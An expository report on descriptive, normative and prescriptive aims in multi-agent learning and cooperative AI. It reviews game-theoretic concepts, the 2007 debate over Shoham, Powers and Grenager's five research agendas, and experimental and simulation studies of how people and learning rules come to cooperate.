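# Descriptive, normative and prescriptive aims in multi-agent learning and cooperative AI

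## Games, learning rules and three kinds of question

Multi-agent learning is the study of agents that learn while the agents around them are also learning. The agents may be people, animals, firms or computer programs. The subject draws on artificial intelligence and game theory, which analyses choices whose results depend on what others choose. It is nearly as old as game theory. George Brown proposed its best-known early procedure, fictitious play, in 1951.

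People do this research for different reasons. An economist may want a model of how bidders adapt to each other in an auction, while an engineer wants a bidding program that makes money. Both can succeed without learning whether the auction leaves its bidders better off. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) argued that researchers were pursuing five separate agendas, often without naming them, and that this made their results hard to compare. A journal published the paper in 2007 along with an issue of replies. The complaint is also relevant to cooperative AI, which Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* as research to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. This newer field uses many of the games and methods of multi-agent learning, and may share its ambiguities.

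### Games and learning rules

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs that depend on everyone's actions together. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the classic payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it looks like this, the row player's payoff coming first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
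| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who meet once and care only about their own points will therefore both defect, and they will get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

That pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. A strategy may be mixed, meaning that the player picks among actions at random with chosen probabilities. If players may mix, every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. Vidal, in *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, points out two weaknesses. A game can have several equilibria, and the definition gives no way to choose among them. Players who act together can also sometimes all gain by leaving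 an equilibrium, as can two prisoners who both defect.

An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. Every outcome except mutual defection is Pareto-efficient. Even the two in which one player gets nothing qualify, because the player who gets 5 would get less in any other outcome.

In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same stage game repeatedly. A *stochastic game* is more general. It has several stage games, and the current one and the players' actions in it determine the probability of each possible next one. Two boats fishing the same stock are playing a stochastic game, since today's catch changes the payoffs from tomorrow's choices. To add up payoffs over time, theorists usually multiply a payoff that arrives $t$ rounds from now by $\delta^t$, where the discount factor $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. In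 laboratory experiments, $\delta$ is normally the probability that the game continues for another round, so a game with $\delta = 0.75$ lasts four rounds on average.

A *learning rule* is a procedure that maps an agent's past experience to its next action. In a repeated game, this is nearly the same thing as a strategy, since a strategy has to specify an action after every possible history. Shoham and colleagues remark that most such strategies embody some learning rule. Some involve little learning in the everyday sense. A player following Grim, for example, cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. In fictitious play, which looks more like learning, the player counts the opponent's past actions, treats their frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, and plays the best reply. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has thrown rock twice, paper twice and scissors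 once, a fictitious player assigns them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and throws paper.

Researchers often test a learning rule in *self-play*, against copies of itself. The results can be poor even when the rule looks sensible. Vidal describes a game in which two fictitious players do badly whenever they choose the same action. Both start by expecting the other to choose B, so both choose A. Their counts now favour A, so both choose B. They keep choosing the same action for ever and always get the worst payoff in the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, fictitious players never cooperate. They assume the opponent acts according to fixed probabilities, and defection gives a higher payoff whatever those probabilities are. Two fictitious players each score 1 per round, while two Grim players each score 3.

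How much the players' interests overlap also matters. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish games of *pure common interest*, in which whatever raises one player's payoff raises the others' too, from games of *pure conflict*, in which one player's gain always comes with another's loss. Everything in between is a *mixed-motive game*. A team of warehouse robots with one shared score has pure common interest, while rock-paper-scissors is pure conflict. The prisoner's dilemma is mixed, since both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection but each would rather exploit the other. Pure conflict is rarer than its prominence in AI research suggests. If we distinguish games only by how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 two-player games with two actions each, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

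### Describing, idealising and advising

The vocabulary for separating aims comes from decision theory, which had long distinguished descriptive from normative analysis. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky added a third category, prescriptive analysis, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988). Descriptive analysis studies how real people choose, and a descriptive model is good if it matches their choices. Normative analysis determines how an ideally rational person would choose, usually by working out the consequences of axioms, and is judged by whether the ideal is acceptable. Prescriptive analysis is meant to help actual people, who have limited attention and half-formed preferences, choose better, and is judged by whether they do.

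In one of their examples, experimenters asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Under treatment A, 10 patients in 100 die during treatment and 38 are alive after five years. Under treatment B, nobody dies during treatment and 26 are alive after five years. When the experimenters gave these figures as deaths, 61% preferred B, compared with 37% when they gave them as survivors.

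That is a descriptive finding, and a large one. The usual normative theory doesn't allow for it, because the two versions carry identical information and a rational chooser would answer both the same way. But telling a patient to be consistent does not tell her which treatment to have. To help her decide, Bell and colleagues suggest matching up the outcomes of the two treatments and removing the ones they share, which account for 78 cases in 100. That leaves 10 deaths during treatment and 12 people who live past five years for A, and one death later in the first year and 21 between the first year and the fifth for B. Some patients will find this easier to think about. Others may object that the method has removed something they care about, and an adviser has to take that objection seriously in a way that a theorist of ideal choice does not. An objection to one of the three kinds of analysis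 may not apply to the other two.

All this concerns a single decision-maker. With two players, we also have to ask which outcome is good when they want different things, and the original scheme was not designed to answer that question.

### The prisoner's dilemma under each question

How often real players cooperate is a descriptive question that a payoff table alone cannot answer. In *How economic rewards affect cooperation reconsidered*, Kagel and Schley (2013) had 114 students play the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, with a 0.75 chance of another round, to test whether large numerals (300 for the same money as 3) make people more cooperative, as earlier psychologists had reported. They found no significant effect. In their analysis of opening moves, students cooperated 57.8% of the time with the large numerals and 65.4% with the small ones. In a second experiment, players faced a computer that used tit-for-tat,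 a rule that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Those who played for money cooperated in 56% to 64% of rounds, and those who played for nothing in 33% to 42%. The two groups came from different departments' subject pools, so money may not fully explain the difference.

Equilibrium is a different matter, and here the payoff table and $\delta$ are enough. Suppose both players follow Grim. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, worth $3/(1-\delta)$ in all. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

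$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying through by $1-\delta$ gives $3 \ge 5 - 4\delta$, so $\delta \ge 1/2$. The player faces the same comparison in every later round, so waiting to defect does not help. After a defection, the best reply to a player who will always defect is to defect too, which makes the punishment credible. Two Grim players are therefore in equilibrium whenever the discount factor is at least 1/2. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) reaches the same threshold on a rescaled version of the game, with mutual defection worth 0, one-sided defection worth 1 to the defector and mutual cooperation worth 0.5.

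The students in the laboratory played at 0.75, well above the threshold, so universal cooperation was a possible equilibrium. Universal defection was also an equilibrium, as it is at every value of $\delta$, so the theory does not predict which will occur. The students' behaviour fell between the two. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices from 15 papers and found more cooperation where an equilibrium could support it. By their seventh repeated game, about 49% of players opened with cooperation in those conditions, against 14% where no equilibrium could support it. But roughly half still defected where cooperation could be sustained, which contradicts the common practice among economists of assuming cooperation wherever it is a possible equilibrium.

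Which outcome is *good* is a separate question from how the students behave or where the threshold lies. If the measure is total payoff, mutual cooperation is best, with 6 per round against 5 for one-sided defection and 2 for mutual defection. Taking turns at exploiting each other is also worse than steady cooperation, since it gives each player an average of 2.5 per round instead of 3. The discount factor does not affect this ranking. At $\delta = 0.1$ cooperation between Grim players is not an equilibrium, and few people would attempt it, but its total of 6 is still higher than the 2 from mutual defection. The choice to add up payoffs also needs a defence. Pareto efficiency, a weaker standard, rules out mutual defection but does not rank 3 and 3 against 5 and 0.

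A player who wants advice needs something else again. Here are the expected total payoffs of two rules at $\delta = 0.75$, against three opponents:

| | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent plays Grim | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| **Grim** | 12 | 12 | 3 |

No rule is best in every column. Cooperating does better against a Grim player, and defecting does better against either of the others. If the opponent is either a Grim player or a constant defector, Grim is the better choice when the chance of meeting Grim exceeds one in five. But in a population with equal numbers of all three types, constant defection earns an average of about 10.7, compared with 9 for Grim. Any prescription therefore needs an assumption about the opponents, unless a designer controls both players and wants the highest total, in which case the designer has both cooperate.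 Shoham and colleagues call this team case "prescriptive, cooperative" and the case of an agent seeking its own reward "prescriptive, non-cooperative".

*Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) tested whether people play as they should when there is no uncertainty about the opponent. Participants played against a computer and were told that it followed Grim and what that meant. The payoffs were different (120, 75, 30 and 15) but the threshold was again 1/2, so the right advice was to cooperate throughout if the chance of another round was above one half, and otherwise to defect throughout. Between 1% and 3% of the participants did that in every game. In one group of students, 52% went back to cooperating at least once after their own defection had made the computer defect for good, which can only lose points. The students in that group did respond to the chance of another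 round, though. Their rate of cooperation in the first round rose from 10% when that chance was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7. The correct advice would still have been a very inaccurate description of how people played.

### Meanings of "normative"

Most of these terms are safe enough to use once defined, but "normative" causes more trouble because writers on multi-agent learning use it in at least three ways.

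In its ordinary sense, a normative claim is about what is good or what ought to be, such as the claim that a total of 6 is better than a total of 2. Shoham and colleagues used the word, "for lack of a better term", for the project of finding which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other. In their usage, the 1/2 threshold is a normative result and the comparison of totals is not, which is nearly the reverse of what a newcomer would expect. "Normative" can also refer to social norms, the unwritten rules of a community, such as queuing. Computer scientists who build "normative" agents often mean programs that can learn or follow such rules, and they may hold no view on whether a given rule is good. Dafoe and colleagues class norms in this sense as informal institutions that can support cooperation. In the same paper, they use the word in a different sense when they write of a human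 having "normative priority" over a machine, meaning that the human's preferences come first.

Decision theorists use "normative" in yet another sense. *Judgment and decision making* (Fischhoff, 2010) describes normative analysis as identifying the best course of action given the decision maker's own values. That works for one person with one set of values, but it does not determine how to weigh one player's payoff of 5 against another's 0. Bell and colleagues add that some authors treat "normative" and "prescriptive" as synonyms.

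From here on, this report uses *normative* only in its ordinary sense, for questions about which outcomes are good. The *equilibrium agenda* is the search for learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, whatever it was called in the original papers. *Prescriptive* describes advice on how an agent should learn or act, and *social norms* are the unwritten rules of a community.

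## The 2007 argument that the field was asking five questions at once

Shoham, Powers and Grenager presented a first version of their paper in 2002 at a workshop on multi-agent learning at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. They wrote a survey in May 2003 and presented a later version of the paper in autumn 2004 at a symposium of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the final version in 2007. Over those years, they widened their critique from one family of algorithms to the whole field and stopped telling AI researchers which question to work on.

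### An algorithm without a question

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2003) surveyed attempts to adapt Q-learning, a standard method for a single learner, to several learners at once. A Q-learner estimates the total reward it can expect from taking each action in each state. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it took slightly towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached. It takes a state's value to be that of the best action available there.

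When other agents are present, the reward depends on what everyone does. Researchers therefore gave each agent $i$ an estimate for every combination of actions $\vec a$, and updated it like this:

$$Q_i(s,\vec a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,\vec a) + \alpha\,\big[R_i(s,\vec a) + \delta V_i(s')\big]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next state, $R_i$ the agent's reward, $\alpha$ the step size and $\delta$ the discount factor. The value of the next state, $V_i(s')$, is hard to define because it can no longer be the value of the agent's best action, which depends on what the other agents do. In games of pure conflict, a natural substitute is the most the agent can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. In games where all agents get the same payoff, $V_i(s')$ can be the value of the best joint action. For the games in between, Hu and Wellman proposed Nash-Q in 1998, which treats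 the estimates for $s'$ as a payoff table and uses the agent's payoff at a Nash equilibrium of that table.

But a table can have several equilibria. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. With the payoffs in the survey, both get 2 if both yield and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 1. This game has three equilibria, worth 3, 1 and 1.5 to a given driver, and Nash-Q has no rule for choosing the single value it needs. Hu and Wellman's convergence result avoided this problem by covering only games in which, at every step of the calculation, the table of estimates had either one outcome that was best for everybody or a solution like those of pure-conflict games. This condition was hard to check in advance, and Shoham and colleagues could find few natural games that met it apart from those that earlier methods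 already handled.

Shoham and colleagues thought these awkward results had a deeper cause. They asked what question Nash-Q was meant to answer, and offered four candidates. The descriptive agenda was to model how people learn among other learners. The other three were prescriptive: to write learning rules for a team under one designer, to find learning rules in equilibrium with each other, and to build the best agent for a given set of opponents. The pure-conflict algorithm fitted the last of these, and the work on shared payoffs fitted the design of teams. Nash-Q and its successors didn't seem to fit any of the four. Shoham and colleagues recommended that AI researchers concentrate on building the best agent for given opponents, which they called "the AI agenda", though they admitted that most of the field did something else.

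### The argument in its final form

By the time of the final paper, the literature had grown too large to list, and Shoham and colleagues widened their complaint to include game theory. They began with the most common kind of published result, which was that if all players use the same learning rule, their play converges to an equilibrium of the stage game, usually with only two players. The results on fictitious play are typical. The frequencies of the players' actions approach an equilibrium in zero-sum games, in nearly all two-player games with two actions each, and in games that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions, but not in every game.

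Shoham and colleagues then asked why anyone should want such a result. Two-player self-play might be an especially important case, or just the one in which proofs are easiest. Failure to converge is not obviously a problem either. In the prisoner's dilemma, two fictitious players settle on mutual defection, the stage game's only equilibrium. Two Grim players always cooperate and score three times as much, but they fail a test of convergence to that equilibrium, which fictitious play passes.

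They concluded that results without a stated question are hard to evaluate or compare, and that researchers should state the problem they are solving and how to tell whether they have solved it. They thought that inventing a learning rule and checking whether it sometimes converges was not well motivated in itself. They also wanted experiments alongside the proofs, because algorithms that meet a formal criterion often fail in practice, and some that work in practice don't meet the criterion. In their own work, they ran new algorithms against the leading alternatives on a broad collection of games.

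It is hard to judge how well the literature fitted this description. Shoham and colleagues called their sample representative but very partial, and they did not count how many papers left their aims unstated. They also named exceptions, such as researchers on no-regret learning, who began with a standard of performance and then looked for rules that met it. (An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always taking one fixed action, if the others had still acted as they did.) Game theorists also had a reason to study convergence, as was acknowledged in the 2003 survey, because equilibrium is their central concept and they lacked an accepted account of how players would reach one.

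That motive is descriptive, however, so it only justifies studying rules that resemble how somebody learns. Shoham and colleagues thought theorists sometimes hurried past this requirement to reach the convergence proof. Two prominent theorists, Fudenberg and Levine (2007), agreed in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*. They acknowledged a "rush to equilibrium" and wrote that there was no point in analysing the convergence of arbitrary rules. They wanted some reason to think that a rule was a plausible approximation of behaviour in a case of interest.

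### Five agendas and their tests

The list had grown to five agendas by 2004. *On the Agenda(s) of Research on Multi-Agent Learning*, Kamar and Hendrix's (2006) class slides on that year's version, includes a new agenda that treats learning as an iterative way to solve a game. It also lists an "equilibrium agenda" and an "AI agenda", which had kept their old names. For the final paper, Shoham and colleagues renamed several agendas and moved the equilibrium agenda out of the prescriptive group.

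| Agenda in 2007 | Name in 2003 | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | (not listed) | The procedure finds the property of the game that someone wants to know |
| Descriptive | Descriptive | The model agrees with how people, animals or organisations behave |
| "Normative" (here, the equilibrium agenda) | Equilibrium agenda | The learning rules are in equilibrium with each other |
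| Prescriptive, cooperative | Distributed AI agenda | The team's joint behaviour earns a lot for the computing, communication and learning time it needs |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | AI agenda | The agent earns a high reward against a chosen class of opponents |

The new computational agenda weakens the complaint that started the project, because Nash-Q calculates equilibrium values by repeated updating and so arguably belongs there. In 2007 Shoham and colleagues did not repeat the claim that Nash-Q fitted none of the agendas. They wrote only that results for mixed-motive games had been less satisfactory. They also dropped their advice to the AI community and acknowledged that people would disagree about which agendas mattered most, though they still placed their own recent work under the non-cooperative agenda.

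Applying all five tests to fictitious play shows why they need to be kept apart. Brown proposed fictitious play as a way to calculate an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the frequencies it generates correctly approach one third for each action. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether anybody would play that way, and a faster method would be better. Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*, pointed out that direct algorithms are often more efficient, and saw a use for learning mainly where the rules of the game are unknown or where nobody has a direct algorithm for that class of games.

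Fictitious play very poorly describes Kagel and Schley's students, who often cooperated. But it passes the equilibrium agenda's test in the prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to an opponent who always defects is also to defect. Shoham and colleagues asked a harder question of this kind, whether fictitious play and Q-learning, with suitable starting values, are in equilibrium with each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They knew of only one published attempt to pursue the agenda, by Brafman and Tennenholtz.

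A designer who controls both players cares about how well the pair does and has no use for equilibrium, since neither player can depart from its program. In Vidal's game, two fictitious players never escape the worst payoff, so the designer should pick another rule. For an agent seeking its own reward, the best choice depends on the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection is the best reply to a constant cooperator, but against Grim, at a discount factor of 0.75, it earns a fictitious player a third less than it could have earned. Shoham and colleagues required researchers to justify their choice of opponents as well as the agent, because the agent can't be judged without specifying its opponents. Someone who reported only that fictitious play "works" could mean any of these things.

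None of the five tests measures whether the outcome is good for the players, even though one of the agendas was called normative. The cooperative agenda comes closest, but Shoham and colleagues modelled it as a game in which all agents have the same payoff, so the players cannot disagree about which outcome is best.

### Objections from the special issue

Rakesh Vohra and Michael Wellman edited a special issue of the journal built around the paper. The reading list for *Multiagent learning*, a unit of an online course at Athabasca University, includes the editors' introduction and eleven replies from economists, computer scientists and engineers. Some respondents worked within one agenda. In *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, Erev and Roth (2007) kept to description and argued that surprisingly simple models without foresight can predict how people learn in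 some multi-agent settings. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman proposed a hierarchy of prescriptive goals. Monderer and Tennenholtz wrote about learning equilibrium, a project Tennenholtz had begun with Brafman.

Of the replies that addressed the whole list, only Tuyls and Parsons's *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning* (2007) rejected the idea of a taxonomy. They accepted all five agendas and agreed that researchers should be clearer about their aims. But they doubted that every piece of work fits into a single scheme, which they took Shoham and colleagues to imply without quite saying so. They compared the field to a stew whose ingredients have flavoured each other, and thought that the most interesting work often combined agendas.

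Their own subject, evolutionary game theory, studies populations in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. One of their examples compares two designs for a market with many buyers and sellers. In a continuous auction, a trade can take place whenever someone makes an offer, while a clearing house matches buyers and sellers only at set times. Suppose five traders start with a bidding strategy that imitates people, five start with one made for software, and all of them gradually switch to whichever earns more. All ten end up with the software strategy in the clearing house, but with the one that imitates people in the continuous auction.

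This is both a calculation of where a market will settle and a prediction about traders, so it belongs to both the computational and the descriptive agendas. It assumes that traders choose from a handful of known strategies, which Tuyls and Parsons conceded is open to dispute. If real traders don't choose this way, the calculation can still be right while the prediction is wrong.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) mixes even more of these questions. It compares two learning rules. A selfish learner tries small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. The alternative rule mostly tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two payoffs are close, and gives more weight to narrowing the gap when they are far apart. McAvoy and colleagues simulated a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which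 a player can give up 1 point to give the other player 2. Two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation in about 6% of runs, but when one of them used the alternative rule, most pairs cooperated. They then let the rules compete in a population. Selfish learning won if the players had only a few learning steps before their payoffs counted, and died out if they had more than about 60.

They also went back to an experiment in which people had unknowingly played against a computer program, either a generous one or an extortionate one. Cooperating in every round earned people the most money against either program, but against the extortionate one it also left them furthest behind their opponent. People cooperated in about 31% of the early rounds. By the end they cooperated in 85.4% of rounds with the generous program and 33.3% with the extortionate one.

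This study fits under more than one heading, and combining a design problem with evidence about people makes it more interesting. Tuyls and Parsons were right about that. But each part still needs its own test. The simulations show how the alternative rule performs against a selfish learner, which would be useful to know even if no human had ever used the rule. The experiment is evidence against selfish learning as a description of people, but it doesn't show that they use the alternative. The gap between the programs also disappeared when participants knew they were playing a computer, which suggests that they cared about fairness to or from another person.

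Tuyls and Parsons raised another objection that is harder to settle. They thought the cooperative and non-cooperative prescriptive agendas eventually merge, because most agents cooperate with some peers and compete with others, and the partners change over time. They borrowed an example from Rosenschein and Zlotkin, who studied automated negotiation. Each parent in a suburb wants only to get their own children to school quickly, but the parents may agree to share the driving because it saves all of them time. From a distance, the result looks like a centrally planned transport service.

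The 2007 list covers advising one parent and programming a fleet of cars that belongs to one owner. It has no entry for somebody who wants the whole suburb to do well but has to leave each parent free to refuse. Economists who work on mechanism design, the design of rules for self-interested people, are in that position, and Dafoe and colleagues' programme for cooperative AI is in much the same one.

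Gordon's *Agendas for Multi-Agent Learning* (2006) partly filled that gap. This Carnegie Mellon technical report (CMU-ML-06-116), a longer version of Gordon's reply in the journal, keeps the five agendas and adds two for decisions made before any agent starts learning. One of these, modelling, is deciding how to represent the situation. For example, a team of robots playing capture the flag could reason about raw laser readings and the force applied by each motor, or only about behaviours such as "patrol" and "chase". The detailed model is more accurate but nearly impossible to work with, and Gordon wanted engineering principles for deciding what to leave out.

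Design means changing the situation itself, for instance by letting robots send messages, agreeing on a way to break ties or allowing agents to sign contracts. Gordon's example is a factory whose suppliers deliver parts with their own robotic trucks. The manufacturer has to choose how much to tell the suppliers about its operations. The suppliers need enough information to plan their deliveries, but too much would be unwieldy and might expose the manufacturer's private business. The arrangement matters a lot because some versions of the problem have an equilibrium in which the factory and all the trucks stand idle.

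These additions create an evaluation problem that the original list did not bring out. If the agents do badly, the model, the rules or the learning algorithms may be at fault, and a trial run won't show which. Gordon therefore wanted guarantees that hold for whole classes of algorithms, and found the existing ones too weak. For example, suppose two people go out every weekend and would rather go together, although one prefers opera and the other football. An evening together is worth 4 to the person who prefers that event and 3 to the other, and an evening apart is worth nothing to either. With a discount factor of 0.99, the common guarantees ensure each person a total of only about 170, while taking turns would give them about 350 each.

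Gordon did not think the lower figure could reasonably count as successful learning, even where it is compatible with equilibrium. Gordon preferred to test whether learners reach an equilibrium that is Pareto-efficient among the possible equilibria. This standard concerns outcomes, and Gordon included the welfare of one or more of the agents among the possible aims of design. This is closer to a normative question in the ordinary sense than anything in the 2007 list. But it does not settle how to divide the gains. If the football fan gets football most weekends, that is a result of skill at negotiation, in Gordon's view, and not a failure to learn.

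Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, welcomed the attempt at classification but objected that Shoham and colleagues had defined nearly everything in the language of game theory, which Stone feared would push a lot of AI research to the margins. The main example was simulated robot soccer, in which each player has ten teammates and eleven opponents, works from incomplete information and has to decide ten times a second where to move or when to kick. This is formally a game, but Stone saw little hope of finding an equilibrium or any other optimal solution, so writing it down as a game would not help anybody build a better player. Stone's own soccer agents had learned particular skills, such as how and where to pass, without an explicit model of what their opponents would do.

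Stone made a similar point about auctions of radio spectrum, which are usually presented as a success of game theory. The theorists had to simplify the problem to analyse it, and bidders repeatedly found ways to exploit the resulting rules.

All this counts against the formal setting more than against the list of aims. Someone building a soccer team wants the eleven players to coordinate and to beat the teams they are likely to meet. Those are the two prescriptive aims, and we can state both without mentioning equilibrium. Stone partly accepted this by saying that the non-cooperative agenda was "perhaps" an exception to the charge that every entry was game-theoretic. The list does lack Stone's own question of whether agents can learn such things at all.

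The answer has since been yes for some games of comparable difficulty. *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) describes two successes from 2019. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players at the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game between teams of five. Both were judged by whether they won against strong human opponents, which is the standard of success in the non-cooperative agenda.

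Sandholm changed less, offering a "slight refinement" of the list. Sandholm called the descriptive agenda circular "in a way" but saw an advantage in this. Sandholm also warned against treating the list as rigid, since other sensible agendas might turn up and people could do senseless work within the existing ones. This limits what the advice of 2007 could achieve. If researchers name their agenda, readers know which test to apply, but the researchers may still have chosen a poor learning rule or an irrelevant set of opponents.

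Fudenberg and Levine accepted the categories and ranked them for economists. They put description and prediction first, and mainly wanted to know when to expect play to look like an equilibrium and what to expect when it doesn't. They saw computation as more a matter for computer scientists. They had little interest in the equilibrium agenda, which assumes what they wanted to explain, and thought that work on cooperative teams might be somewhat useful for mechanism design.

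They also thought the categories could support one another. Rules for learning in games have evolved over a long time, so people may well use the ones that earn good payoffs. Advice about which rules to use could then also help predict behavior. In their own research, they had started with a prescriptive aim, to find rules that always do at least as well as the best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. This led them to a smoothed form of fictitious play, in which the player usually but not always chooses the best reply, and they came to expect that it would also describe people better than the exact form.

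This seems sensible as a source of hypotheses, but the inference can fail. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, people knew the computer's rule, yet hardly anyone played correctly throughout. They may have had no chance to develop good habits for such an artificial situation. If so, the result doesn't count against Fudenberg and Levine where games are familiar, but it does mean that a rule that performs well still has to be tested against behaviour.

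### The agendas in later surveys, textbooks and papers

Some of those who gave the advice were among the first to follow it. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) presented their work on learning algorithms as a contribution to one of the five agendas, and referred readers to the 2004 version for the list. Two of the critics, Tuyls and Stone, also used the list in *Multiagent Learning Paradigms*, citing the five agendas as an exploration of the questions the field was trying to answer. Teachers used the special issue too. Albrecht and Stone put it first in the further reading for their 2017 tutorial, *Multiagent Learning*, and Athabasca University told students to start with the issue's opening paper and then choose one or two others to read closely.

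The underlying problem lasted longer. A year after the special issue, Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter (2008), in *A comprehensive survey of multi-agent reinforcement learning*, still called the formal statement of the learning goal a central issue in the field. Yang and Wang list the agendas in a table in their survey, but they organise their chapters on algorithms by type of game, covering games with identical interests, zero-sum games, general-sum games and games with very many players. A chapter on any one type can contain work with several different aims.

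Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer shortened the list to three agendas in their textbook on multi-agent reinforcement learning. Dizaji (2024) summarises their version in *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching*. The computational agenda is to calculate solutions to games, the prescriptive agenda is about how agents behave and perform during learning, and the descriptive agenda is to simulate how a population of people or animals actually behaves. This version drops the equilibrium agenda, which Fudenberg and Levine would not have objected to, and has one prescriptive agenda instead of two, much as Tuyls and Parsons had wanted. As a result, readers can no longer tell from the word "prescriptive" alone whether an author is designing a team or a single self-interested agent.

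Some papers state their agenda and others don't, but nobody appears to have counted how many do. Dizaji names one, for example, while McAvoy and colleagues present their mix of simulation and experiment without using the agenda labels.

Dizaji's paper is another example of a label used without its original test. It extends the AI-Economist, a simulation in which agents gather materials, trade and build houses while a planner sets their taxes. Dizaji asks which system of government best helps agents develop communication and teaching, calls this a descriptive question, and finds that the most collectivist system does. The evidence comes from simulations of six artificial agents, but under the 2007 definition, a descriptive claim would also have to agree with how people behave under such governments.

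Dizaji also calls the original AI-Economist descriptive, but its planner searches for the tax schedule that makes the simulated society more productive or more equal. Someone who uses it to choose a tax policy wants advice, and has already decided that productivity or equality is worth having.

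## Describing how people and machines learn from one another

A descriptive claim about learning concerns particular agents, such as the students in an experiment, the traders in a market or one version of a language model. Shoham and colleagues wanted formal models of learning that agree with how people, animals or organisations behave, and researchers can test a model of an AI system in the same way. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to say who is playing, what they know about the game, whom they meet and what they can observe. The model must predict something measurable, such as how often people cooperate and how that changes with practice. The data refute the model if they differ from its prediction by more than chance would explain.

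An experiment from the 1960s contradicted a prediction shared by a family of learning rules. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma 300 times. Each player gained 1 if both cooperated and lost 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 10 and the cooperator lost 10. According to Erev and Roth, people cooperated about 30% of the time in rounds 51 to 100 and more than half the time in the last 50 rounds. Fictitious play and similar rules predict that cooperation will fall, because defection earns more whatever the opponent has done so far.

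Danieli repeated the experiment in 2000 and added a condition in which groups of four people changed partners at random after every round. In the last 50 rounds, the fixed pairs cooperated 65% of the time and the re-matched players 15%. The simple rules predicted the behavior of the fixed pairs poorly and that of the re-matched players much more accurately, although the payoffs were the same. A description of how people learn is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who interacts with whom.

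### Propensities and payoffs

The best-known descriptive model of this kind comes from Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*. They took its main idea from psychology, where experiments on people and animals had long shown that they tend to repeat choices that turned out well. Each player has a number for each strategy $k$, its propensity $q_k$. If the player uses strategy $k$ in round $t$ and earns $x$, only that strategy's propensity changes:

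$$q_k(t+1) = q_k(t) + x$$

The player then picks each strategy with a probability equal to its share of the total:

$$p_k(t) = \frac{q_k(t)}{\sum_j q_j(t)}$$

Suppose a player starts with a propensity of 5 for each of two actions, tries the first and earns 4. The propensities become 9 and 5, and the probability of choosing the first action rises from 50% to 64%. Had both propensities started at 50, the same payoff would have raised it only to 52%. As payoffs accumulate, each new one has less effect, so learning starts fast and then slows, as psychologists had also observed. The player doesn't need to know anyone else's payoffs, or even that there is another player.

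Roth and Erev tested the model on three games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 1,000 tokens, and the other accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In the market game, several buyers, usually nine, bid for a single object, and the seller accepts or refuses the highest bid. In the third game, two players contribute to a shared good in turn, and only the larger contribution counts. In each game, one player should end up with nearly all the gains if everyone prefers a small gain to nothing and expects the others to do the same.

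People in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States played the first two games ten times against changing opponents. By the tenth market round, the share of bids at the highest feasible prices, which the equilibrium predicts, ranged from almost 40% to over 70% across countries. In the ultimatum game, the most common first-round demand was 500 in all four countries. By the tenth round, nobody was close to the predicted 995 or 1,000. The most common demand was still 500 in Slovenia and the United States and had risen to 600 in Israel, while Japan had peaks at 550 and 600.

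Like the real players, the simulated players quickly reached equilibrium in the market game but stayed far from it in the ultimatum game, where the differences between countries grew much as they had in the experiment. The update rule may explain this. In a simplified version with 10 units to divide, a proposer who demands 9 and is refused adds nothing to the propensity for that demand, while one who successfully demands 5 adds 5. A responder who accepts 1 unit adds only 1 to the propensity to accept such an offer. Proposers therefore learn to make moderate demands faster than responders learn to accept very little.

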